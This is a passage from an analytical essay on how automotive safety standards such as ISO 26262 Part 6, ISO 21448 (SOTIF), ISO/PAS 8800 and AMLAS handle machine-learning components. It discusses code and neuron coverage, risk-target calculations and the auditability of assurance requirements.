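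Only the aim attached to each table therefore binds the developer. The table of design principles serves eight properties, including simplicity, robustness and correct flow of data, and a team that achieved all eight by a method unknown in 2018 would comply. Part 6 thus sets process objectives and lists default methods for meeting them, which makes it close to technology-neutral in law.

It falls short in its wording and in placing a heavier burden of argument on unlisted methods. The design principles apply "at the source code level", and one of the eight properties is that subprograms run in the correct order, so even the aims presuppose a program. Under a note to the provision, a rationale based on the listed methods is sufficient, although the note disclaims any bias against other methods. A team using listed methods can therefore cite the table, while a team using an unlisted one has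 to argue from evidence, which may be scarce for a new kind of model. Following a harmonised standard gives much the same advantage.

The evidence on practice is thin and comes mostly from consultants. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by a British engineering firm, reports "tick box" mentalities among users, even though the standard prescribes what to do and not necessarily how. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019), engineers mostly from the safety consultancy exida describe the working rule: a project supplies every document the standard calls for or argues why one is unnecessary. They also note that carmakers expect their suppliers to work this way. A supplier thus has good reason to use the listed method even where it achieves little, because the customer's auditor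 will recognise it. (IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, goes further and recommends against artificial intelligence outright.)

### How much carries over to a learned model

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo in Canada examined which techniques in the first edition's tables would still be usable if a trained model replaced a unit of code. They counted 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the software architecture. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, with ordinary code joining the units.

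They sorted the 34 techniques into three groups. Some worked unchanged, usually because they treat the unit as a closed box, as in testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also worked, since a tester can corrupt a network's weights much as one corrupts a program's variables. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, because nobody can read a neural network line by line. The rest applied only to code, such as a ban on using one variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained model.

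About 40% of the unit techniques (some 14 of the 34) did not apply at all. The highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, so the tables were least useful where the danger was greatest. Radlak and colleagues cite the study for the more favourable figure that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques were usable directly or after adaptation. They point out, however, that it did not examine how well the usable techniques catch the failures peculiar to learned models. This limitation matters more than the exact percentage, because an applicable method can still provide no evidence of safety.

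Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report counts 83 methods across Part 6 and traces the trouble to two features of learned models. One is the lack of a complete specification, since nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian. The other is that people cannot interpret the model's inner workings. For each obstacle they calculated the share of methods that a developer could still use:

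S = Σ C(m)·R(m) / Σ R(m)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m is still usable and 0 if not, and R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

| Condition | Reviews and analyses | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretability | 26% | 97% |

A deep network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable structure. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination, but its score in each column cannot be higher than the lower figure there. So at most about a quarter of the reviews and analyses and half of the tests would remain.

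Their verdicts differ greatly between groups of methods:

| Group of methods | Number | Verdict for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Aimed at programmers, though three could make a model easier to interpret |
| Error detection | 6 | Usable, but three need at least a partial specification |
| Error handling | 4 | Usable |
| Unit design principles | 10 | Poor fit, because they assume step-by-step code |
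| Unit verification | 8 | Walk-through and inspection need an interpretable model; most others need adapting |
| Unit testing | 5 | Usable or adaptable, except for comparing code with a design model |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | Usable with a partial specification |
| Coverage metrics | 3 | Not directly usable, but similar measures exist |

The effect of methods that fit learning systems poorly depends on whether an assessor applies them to the model's weights or to the program that runs the model. The ban on recursion, for example, cannot apply to a file of weights. The short program that multiplies the weights probably contains no recursion, so an assessor who examines that program will report full compliance, even though the rule has placed no constraint on the model.

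Another clause, which is almost impossible for a learned model to meet, requires unit tests to show that the software has its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failed test is serious at every ASIL. Programmers can correct each known failure in handwritten code, but a learned model normally fails some of its tests.

### Proposed repairs

The 2017 paper recommends that the standard state each technique's intent and required maturity, and leave out the details. Instead of banning the reuse of variable names, the standard would require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. This would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, which the tables fit badly too. Requiring "accepted" techniques would be difficult in machine learning, however, because Salay and Czarnecki themselves wrote a year later that most good practice in the field had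 yet to achieve consensus.

Their 2018 report rewrites several clauses and adds new ones. Its central proposal replaces the complete specification with the strongest partial one available, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification might state that pedestrians are less than eight feet tall, which lets the car reject any taller detection. It might also state an invariance:

F(g(x)) = F(x)

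where F is the detector, x is an image, and g is a change that should not matter, such as moving the scene one pixel to the right or adding snow. Such statements concern only inputs and outputs, so they remain meaningful when a developer replaces one model architecture with another.

Other proposals in the report favour particular techniques. A "decision gate" would oblige developers to use ordinary programming wherever they can specify a requirement completely. With suitable sensors, this would cover detecting any obstacle within ten metres, but not detecting pedestrians. Developers who needed machine learning would have to choose the most interpretable type of model that could do the job and, where possible, prefer one with built-in support for the requirement's partial specification. The report's example is a convolutional network, which responds to a shape in much the same way wherever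 it appears in the image. A transformer has to learn most of this from data, so the clause would count against it even if it detected pedestrians better.

The 2017 paper also recommends that the standard allow machine learning only in separate components. Salay and colleagues object to end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, because any division of tasks within the network emerges in training and may change when the developer retrains it. Their objection accurately reflects what ISO 26262 assumes. It shows that the standard provides few ways to judge whether an end-to-end car is less safe, but not that such a car is less safe.

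### What code coverage measures

Coverage is the table entry most likely to become meaningless when a neural network replaces written code. ISO 26262 uses it to check the tests. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the program ran. Code that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. The standard sets no target percentage, but a developer who chooses a low one must give a rationale.

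Suppose part of the braking software reads:

```
brake = False
if near and (closing or pedestrian):
    brake = True
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of each decision's possible outcomes that the tests produce. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay fixed. DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

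| Test | near | closing | pedestrian | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, so it gives full statement coverage. Adding test 2 gives full branch coverage. MC/DC needs all four tests, because tests 1 and 2 show the effect of `near`, tests 1 and 3 show the effect of `closing`, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of `pedestrian`.

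If the programmer types `not pedestrian` by mistake, tests 1 and 2 still pass, but test 3 fails because the car brakes for an object that is neither closing nor a pedestrian. Any set of tests that reaches full MC/DC on the faulty code will expose the error, because it must try both values of `pedestrian` while `near` is true and `closing` is false. In this example, the greater rigour at ASIL D finds more mistakes.

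### Why one input can cover a whole network

The following toy network also decides when to brake. Its inputs, a and b, are scores between 0 and 1 from the camera and the radar for the presence of an obstacle. The car should brake whenever a + b is more than 0.8, and it does brake whenever the output y is above zero.

```
h1 = max(0, a + b - 0.8)
h2 = max(0, a - b - 0.5)
y  = h1 - k * h2
```

The numbers in these lines, including k, are weights that training would normally set. The network is always right with k = 0, but with k = 5 it fails to brake for some obstacles that the camera detects clearly and the radar barely detects.

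| a | b | h1 | h2 | y if k = 0 | y if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 (brakes) | 1.0 (brakes) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 (brakes) | −1.3 (does not brake) |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 (brakes) | 0.38 (brakes) |

Any one of these inputs executes all three lines. There is no `if`, so branch coverage adds nothing, and no decision combines several conditions, so neither does MC/DC. A developer who tests only the input in the top row can report 100% coverage and no failures for both networks. The safe network and the unsafe one pass equally easily, and the ratio R is 1. (The function `max` does conceal a choice, but a real network uses the same line of code for thousands of units, and one image will normally send it both ways.)

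Real networks behave the same way. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, for tasks from reading handwritten digits to steering a car, and every network reached 100% line coverage. In aviation, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage, so the measure loses its power to discriminate.

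### The attempt to count neurons instead

Pei and colleagues proposed to measure the network and not the code that runs it. A neuron is one of the network's small units, such as h1 or h2 above, and a test activates it if its output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons in N that some test in T activates) / (number of neurons in N)

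The ten random inputs that had covered all the code left room for improvement on the new measure. They activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It alters an input until several networks trained for the same task disagree, while also trying to activate more neurons. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The program found thousands of errors. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

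It is less clear how much of this success was due to neuron coverage. In three runs that each started from 2,000 images of digits, Pei and colleagues compared the search with and without the coverage goal. Including the goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and made the generated images more varied, but the number of disagreements fell each time, in one run from 871 to 776. They attributed the drop to fewer repeated errors with the same cause. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a less favourable explanation for results of this kind, which is that the search probably finds errors because it is designed to find them, regardless of coverage.

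Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two established methods for generating images that fool a network, added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage, and compared the resulting sets of tests. In most configurations, the tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used less natural images, and produced a narrower range of wrong answers. A developer who had to meet a coverage target would usually have ended up with worse tests.

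Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated tests to increase coverage and retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the quality of the networks did not rise with it. Tests that followed the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, were more effective. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found coverage-driven testing less effective, but retraining on gradient-based examples did not fix the defects that coverage-driven tests had exposed. Neuron coverage may therefore have some use as one search strategy among several. A standard would need much stronger support, because it would use the coverage percentage as evidence that testing is complete.

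The toy network suggests why the percentage is poor evidence. The input in the bottom row activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%, yet the faulty network still brakes correctly. The fault shows only when h2 is large relative to h1. A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron's effect depends on how strongly it activates and on the other neurons' activations.

Neuron coverage also depends on choices that no requirement fixes. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, whereas Pei and colleagues, using a strict threshold, activated 34% or less with ten. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) tries a refined version that counts neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training. Researchers still disagree about such refinements, and *Revisiting "Revisiting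 Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a recent one that works layer by layer.

Neuron coverage is also more architecture-specific than the code coverage it was meant to replace. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), its original definition primarily suits networks whose neurons output zero when their summed input is negative, although it is easy to adapt. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* notes that a more elaborate coverage criterion assumes every neuron feeds all those in the next layer. The criterion does not extend to attention networks such as transformers, so a standard that had adopted it could not have applied it to them. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki suggested that measures of this kind could serve the intent of the coverage table, but experiments since then give little support to that suggestion.

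### The case for keeping the tables

Compliance with method tables is easy to audit. An assessor can go down the rows, ask for the inspection records and the coverage report, and finish in days without judging an original safety argument. Suppliers know in advance what the customer will want to see, which helps small firms most.

The tables also record experience. One listed aim of restricting a programming language is to exclude constructs that "from experience easily lead to mistakes", such as assigning a new value to a variable inside a condition. No single company would have enough accidents to learn all these lessons itself, and an engineer working only from a general duty of care would miss some.

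The best argument for the tables is that a car with a learned model still contains a lot of ordinary code, which receives the image, resizes it, passes it to the model and acts on its output. If a programmer sends the colour channels in blue, green, red order to a model trained on red, green, blue, even an excellent detector may start to miss pedestrians. Code inspection is a good way to find this mistake. In the three lines of braking code above, `pedestrian` could come from a neural network, and MC/DC would still be the right check on the logic that uses it.

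Conventional code can also limit the damage a learned model does. Salay and Czarnecki describe a "safety envelope", in which a conventional program performs the safety function alone and the model only improves the car's behaviour within limits the program sets. For instance, a simple obstacle detector might decide when the car must stop, while a network distinguishes pedestrians from posts to make the ride smoother. The tables then cover the code on which safety depends, and a developer can replace the network without weakening the safety evidence for that code. But this works only if a conventional program can do the safety-critical job, and an end-to-end network leaves little conventional code for the tables to cover.

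These are good reasons to retain the tables for code, but they do not justify applying them to the model.

### The next edition

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024, and it remains in force. Preparation for a third edition began in autumn 2023. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the new edition will tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning and extend Annex C, which covers configurable software. Annex C is a natural choice because configurable software already depends on data that engineers load separately from the code, as they do with a model's weights. The Chinese version of the article, UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), also mentions new guidance on handling training data and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

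Those plans may change. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training firm Omnex, reports that Part 6 received about 300 comments on the first draft, more than any other part. The update still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and the drift of neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to fill. The expected publication date has also slipped, from 2027 according to UL and HORIBA MIRA to the second quarter of 2028 according to Omnex.

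## SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800: risk targets and rules for all machine learning

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe, but a learned model can hurt people while working as built. For example, an emergency-braking system on a motorway may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard, even though the program ran correctly with the weights that training produced.

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers such cases, and the road-sign example comes from its definitions. ISO (2022) lists what can go wrong in a fault-free system: it may perceive its surroundings wrongly, handle changes in weather or sensor input poorly, or make unexpected decisions. The standard's introduction says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard applies to functions that depend on awareness of the traffic around the car, from emergency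 braking to full automation. It excludes cyberattacks and older systems, such as airbags, for which the industry already has trusted methods.

### Known and unknown hazards

Under SOTIF, hazardous behaviour requires both a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency, and a triggering condition that activates it. The insufficiency may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or a performance limit, such as a camera's range. In the braking example, the insufficiency is the classifier's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town may trigger a hazard directly, while one who falls asleep makes any hazard harder to control.

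The SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they have to search for the unknown ones, mostly by driving and simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the work as a loop. Engineers specify the function, analyse its risks, look for triggering conditions, and change the function if its response to them is unacceptable. They then verify that the system copes with the known scenarios, and they search for new ones. They add any hazardous scenario they find to the known list and repeat the loop until the remaining risk is small enough.

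The four areas depend on the particular system as much as on the road. When a developer replaces the model architecture, the old list of triggering conditions is still useful for testing, but it no longer shows how much remains undiscovered.

SOTIF has no integrity levels. Engineers still judge severity and controllability as in ISO 26262, but only to check whether either is zero. If neither is, they must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed received no ASIL, but they rated its unintended activation 2 for both severity and controllability, so SOTIF still requires the developer to examine the risk further.

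### From a tolerable injury rate to a test

An acceptance criterion defines how much risk is reasonable, either as a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre, or as a comparison. For example, the standard suggests comparing an unwanted steering nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. For numerical criteria, it cites several established principles, including that the new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces, that its safety benefits must outweigh any new risks, and that risk should be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. These principles can produce different numbers for the same car, and the manufacturer chooses among them.

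A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the system meets the criterion, for example a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. An injury rate is usually too low to measure before sale, so Annex C of the standard shows how to derive a target for something more frequent. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, set out the relation, which in simplified notation is

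A_H = R_HB × P_E × P_C × P_S

Here A_H is the accepted rate of harm and R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other terms are the probabilities of each further step towards an injury. Dividing by them gives the tolerable rate of the behaviour:

R_HB = A_H / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

The following values are invented for a car that brakes hard without cause.

| Term | Meaning in this case | Value |
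|---|---|---|
| A_H | Accepted rate of severe injuries from needless braking | 10^−8 per hour |
| P_E | Another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes | 0.05 |
| P_C | The driver behind fails to avoid a collision | 0.1 |
| P_S | The collision causes a severe injury | 0.01 |

The three probabilities multiply to 5 × 10^−5, so the tolerable rate of needless braking is 10^−8 / (5 × 10^−5) = 2 × 10^−4 per hour, or once in 5,000 hours. A developer can show this at 95% confidence with about 15,000 hours of driving and no needless braking, by the test-time formula given earlier, which Annex C also uses. A hundred cars driving around the clock could do that in a little over six days. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours.

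This makes SOTIF's target one of the few tools that remain usable when the architecture changes. The count of needless braking means the same thing whether a convolutional network or a transformer controls the brakes, and a developer can feasibly repeat the count for each new model. The test also covers unknown scenarios, provided that the test drives resemble later use, because it counts needless braking whatever triggered it.

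### What the calculation leaves out

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found three errors in the annex's example. One is in the notation, which should make each probability depend on all the earlier steps, not only the last. The other two can let an unsafe car pass.

The formula covers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury. If ten behaviours could each cause it with the same three probabilities, the formula would allow each a rate of 2 × 10^−4 per hour, and the total injury rate could be ten times the accepted one. Putze and colleagues propose adding the contributions of every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event to get an upper bound on the harm, but the sum includes only the combinations that engineers have identified.

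The annex also takes the three probabilities as known from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. Putze and colleagues point out that the chance of meeting a situation depends on the car, since a route planner that prefers motorways will meet more lorries. A new model can change the other probabilities too. Suppose it brakes without cause as often as the old one, but harder. If the driver behind now fails to avoid the collision 20% of the time, and 3% of collisions cause severe injury, the same rate of 2 × 10^−4 false brakings per hour produces 6 × 10^−8 severe injuries per hour. The new model would pass the 15,000-hour test but cause six times the accepted harm. After changing the model, a developer therefore has to recheck the probabilities as well as repeat the drive.

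Developers can shorten the test further by tracing the behaviour back to still more frequent events inside the system, or by taking credit for redundant sensors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews such methods, several of them from Annex C, and warns that neglected dependencies may invalidate the result. Each further step adds a probability that developers have to justify. Events inside the system are also more likely to disappear when the architecture changes.

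ISO 21448 does not require any of this arithmetic. Putze and colleagues note that the standard contains few sentences with "shall", most of them abstract, and that a developer may evaluate every risk qualitatively. The standard reduces severity and controllability to a yes or no and leaves out exposure, which they consider a step back from the ASIL. They also found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", a term on which the definition of SOTIF depends. These gaps also matter legally, because a German regulation on automated vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

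### What SOTIF says about machine learning

Annex D of SOTIF includes a passage on machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists under the heading "Implications for Machine Learning". The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A developer who replaces handwritten code with a neural network therefore has the same SOTIF obligations as before, plus some advice on meeting them. ISO later took up the annex's concepts in ISO/PAS 8800 and added specific guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence for learned models.

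The standard's main clauses assume a system with separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, and they cover verification of the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuation under separate headings. A developer can follow them for any model architecture as long as one component reports what is on the road and another decides what to do. An end-to-end network has no boundary at which to test the sensing without the planning. The risk target still applies to a car driven by such a network, but much of the advice on finding its weaknesses does not.

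### ISO/PAS 8800, clause by clause

ISO published its first document on AI in road vehicles in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form that requires less agreement than a full standard. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) concentrates on machine learning but "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods". It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends SOTIF to address insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside SOTIF's scope, such as a network that tunes an engine without needing information about traffic. The older standards still cover hazard analysis at the level of the whole vehicle.

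In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements to be feasible. The specification therefore relies on an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. Clause 8 covers the context of this argument, the kinds of evidence that can support it, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the argument. An annex gives an example structure.

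*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through many of the remaining requirements for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI and belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's.

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to define the range of inputs that the AI system will face and derive safety requirements for it. Each requirement must trace back to a requirement on the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of failure. The developer must also tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system about any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs. An imperfect model is acceptable if the rest of the car can compensate. This is a substantial improvement on ISO 26262's unit tests,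 which make it hard to accept a component with known errors.

For the stop signs, Hawkins derives three requirements. The model must detect a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. In each frame without a sign, the probability that it correctly reports none must be above 99%. It must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins then combines the three into mean average precision, a machine-learning score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The model must score at least 0.90, and keep that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

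The wording of a requirement like the 95% figure matters because two detectors can both average 95% over all frames without being equally safe. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 115 frames at 20 frames per second. One detector might miss six scattered frames for every sign, which would do no harm. Another might detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame but never detect the twentieth, so that the car drives past it. Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify how many detections are necessary for each sign, and a requirement in that form would distinguish the two detectors.

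Clause 10 covers the choice of technology. The developer must justify that the chosen AI methods can fulfil the safety requirements, define sufficient measures to ensure that they do, and argue that those measures are effective. The developer must also examine how the computer in the car differs from the one used for development. Hawkins chooses YOLO, a detector that finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image, and observes that driving applications have used it successfully. Any architecture can acquire such a record, but a new one doesn't have it yet, so it starts at the same disadvantage as an unlisted method under ISO 26262.

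Clause 11 requires a life cycle for the datasets, from gathering and checking the data to maintaining them after release. The developer must analyse how gaps in the data could lead to a breach of the safety requirements, specify countermeasures, and keep each data requirement traceable to a safety requirement. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that Britain does not use and adds artificial rain where real pictures are too few. It also merges the warning signs for particular animals into one class, because the data contain few of them. This balances the classes better but adds no pictures of rare signs, which an assessor who checked only the balance would miss.

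Clause 12, on verification and validation, requires the developer to test components alone and together, give every test a pass or fail criterion, and confirm that the AI system still meets its requirements inside the vehicle. The methods for choosing test cases come from ISO 26262, such as dividing inputs into classes and testing at their boundaries. These methods use only inputs and outputs, so a change of architecture does not affect them. In Hawkins's example, the aim is for the model to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. People outside the development team assemble the verification images, and the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test tool's scale. To compare the model with a driver, someone has to establish what density of real fog 0.5 represents and how well drivers see through it.

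Later clauses cover safety analysis, software tools and monitoring in use. Abbaspour and colleagues report that a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. A developer who changes the architecture must therefore review the safety argument again, though the specification does not define how much of the old evidence remains valid.

### Where supervised learning is assumed

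These requirements do not depend on convolutional filters or attention, so ISO/PAS 8800 is close to neutral between model architectures. It is less neutral between learning paradigms. The detailed part of Clause 9, including the advice on metrics and thresholds, is headed "Deriving AI safety requirements on supervised machine learning". Hawkins's score is typical of that setting because calculating it requires images on which people have marked the correct boxes. Another requirement is that developers train models on a training dataset and evaluate them on a validation dataset.

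According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the clause on data applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is not on that list, although it is an obvious way to train the part of a car that plans manoeuvres. Such a planner generates its training data by acting, usually in a simulator. A developer could apply the clause to the simulator as a source of data, but a dataset has no equivalent of the reward that guides the training. If the reward gives too much weight to arriving early, the planner may learn to follow other cars too closely, even if the developer has met every data requirement.

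Reused models are another difficulty. Hawkins's team saves time by starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck, then checks its data requirements against the German images. But the truck's data also affects how the network behaves. If a carmaker uses a large model that another company trained on internet data, it may be unable to inspect most of that data.

The more specific material is in informative annexes, which discuss how to identify software units within a neural network, list architectural measures and describe common performance metrics. Koops recommended this division between general principles and revisable detail for legislation.

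### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. In March it abandoned a proposal for a new edition in parts, which had kept the old wording about machine learning. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set requirements that are independent of AI technology and application, and later parts will refine them for particular methods, such as machine learning.

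The new structure moves assumptions about supervised learning out of the general part, so that a later part could cover rewards and simulators without stretching the rules on datasets. But it is open to Linford's objection to narrow legal categories, because a planner that first imitates human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning could fall under two parts at once. Until those parts exist, the general one may have to be even more abstract than the present text. The SOTIF standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is also being revised, and its new edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

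### Sorting AI by its role and by what engineers know

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, have also produced a technical report for all industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers a way to decide which requirements an AI component needs, but contains none itself. It classifies each use of AI by its role, called the usage level. The examples in this table are illustrative.

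| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates braking software |
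| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A network that keeps longer gaps, so that emergency braking is rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

The report sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, and no known methods suffice for Class III. One component can contain technology from several classes. The software library that multiplies a network's weights may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

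This classification handles technical change unusually well because a class depends on the methods available for assuring a technology, not on the technology's name. A new architecture can begin in Class III and move to Class II once researchers learn how to test it, without any change to the text. The boundary between those two classes is the weak point, because somebody has to decide whether the additional methods are good enough, and a developer who wants to sell a product has a strong incentive to say they are.

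The scheme's one firm rule about learning is that every usage level except D allows only models that finish learning before use. The restriction is sound, because a network that kept adjusting its weights on the road would move away from the behaviour that engineers had tested. It applies to every model architecture. ISO/PAS 8800 draws on the report but does not explicitly use its classes and levels.

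A technical specification, TS 22440, is due to turn the report's ideas into requirements. The proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise and includes specific details on machine learning. Users will also need the functional safety standards for their own industries. The work is unfinished. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

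### AMLAS: a safety argument in stages

Three years before ISO/PAS 8800, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published a method for building the kind of argument that the specification requires. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that the developer fills in for the component. If verification shows that the model fails in some conditions, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

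Technology enters this otherwise neutral argument in the second stage. A first-stage requirement might be that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Hawkins and colleagues describe first-stage requirements as independent of any machine-learning technology. The second stage translates the requirement into something a developer can measure, such as a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian shall be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. That rule only works for a model that draws boxes. If a later model marks individual pixels instead, the developer must repeat the translation, but the original requirement still applies and defines what the new rule has to achieve.

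AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and describes its guidance as likely to be partly useful for other types, such as reinforcement learning. It relies on acceptable risk levels set elsewhere, so even a complete AMLAS argument for a model can be no sounder than the vehicle-level target it starts from.

Borg and colleagues tested AMLAS on SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive application by people other than its creators. Even with a minimal operational design domain, the safety case was large, since AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The team also learned that its formula for choosing the final model included important decisions about trade-offs, such as between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Their result shows that an independent team can complete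 the process, but a test on one simulated system cannot show whether the process separates safe models from unsafe ones.

### Whether anyone can audit such rules

ISO/PAS 8800 requires "sufficient measures", "appropriate" combinations of methods and justifications that something is "reasonable", rather than giving assessors a table to check row by row. Two competent assessors could disagree about all of these. Borg and colleagues remark that SOTIF and AMLAS give high-level guidance whose details "must be chiseled out for each specific case". Rules this general could become vacuous, because a developer might satisfy them with a weak model and a well-written justification.

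Defenders of the general rules can reply that each project should set its own numbers, because its engineers know the car and its roads. Once a team requires a score of 0.90, an assessor can rerun the test to see whether the model reaches it, which is easier than checking whether a measure is "sufficient". Abbaspour and colleagues give a fuller example, a module that checks whether a car is still on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. They require it to classify the location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres, and may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. If the module's confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

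The example also shows that an auditor who checks each threshold against the test report can miss a conflict between thresholds. The module has to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the location that often, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, but the same requirement allows only one in that time. The stricter limit makes the 99% figure redundant, unless it counts whole episodes rather than single classifications, which the requirement doesn't specify. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list only as a proof of concept.

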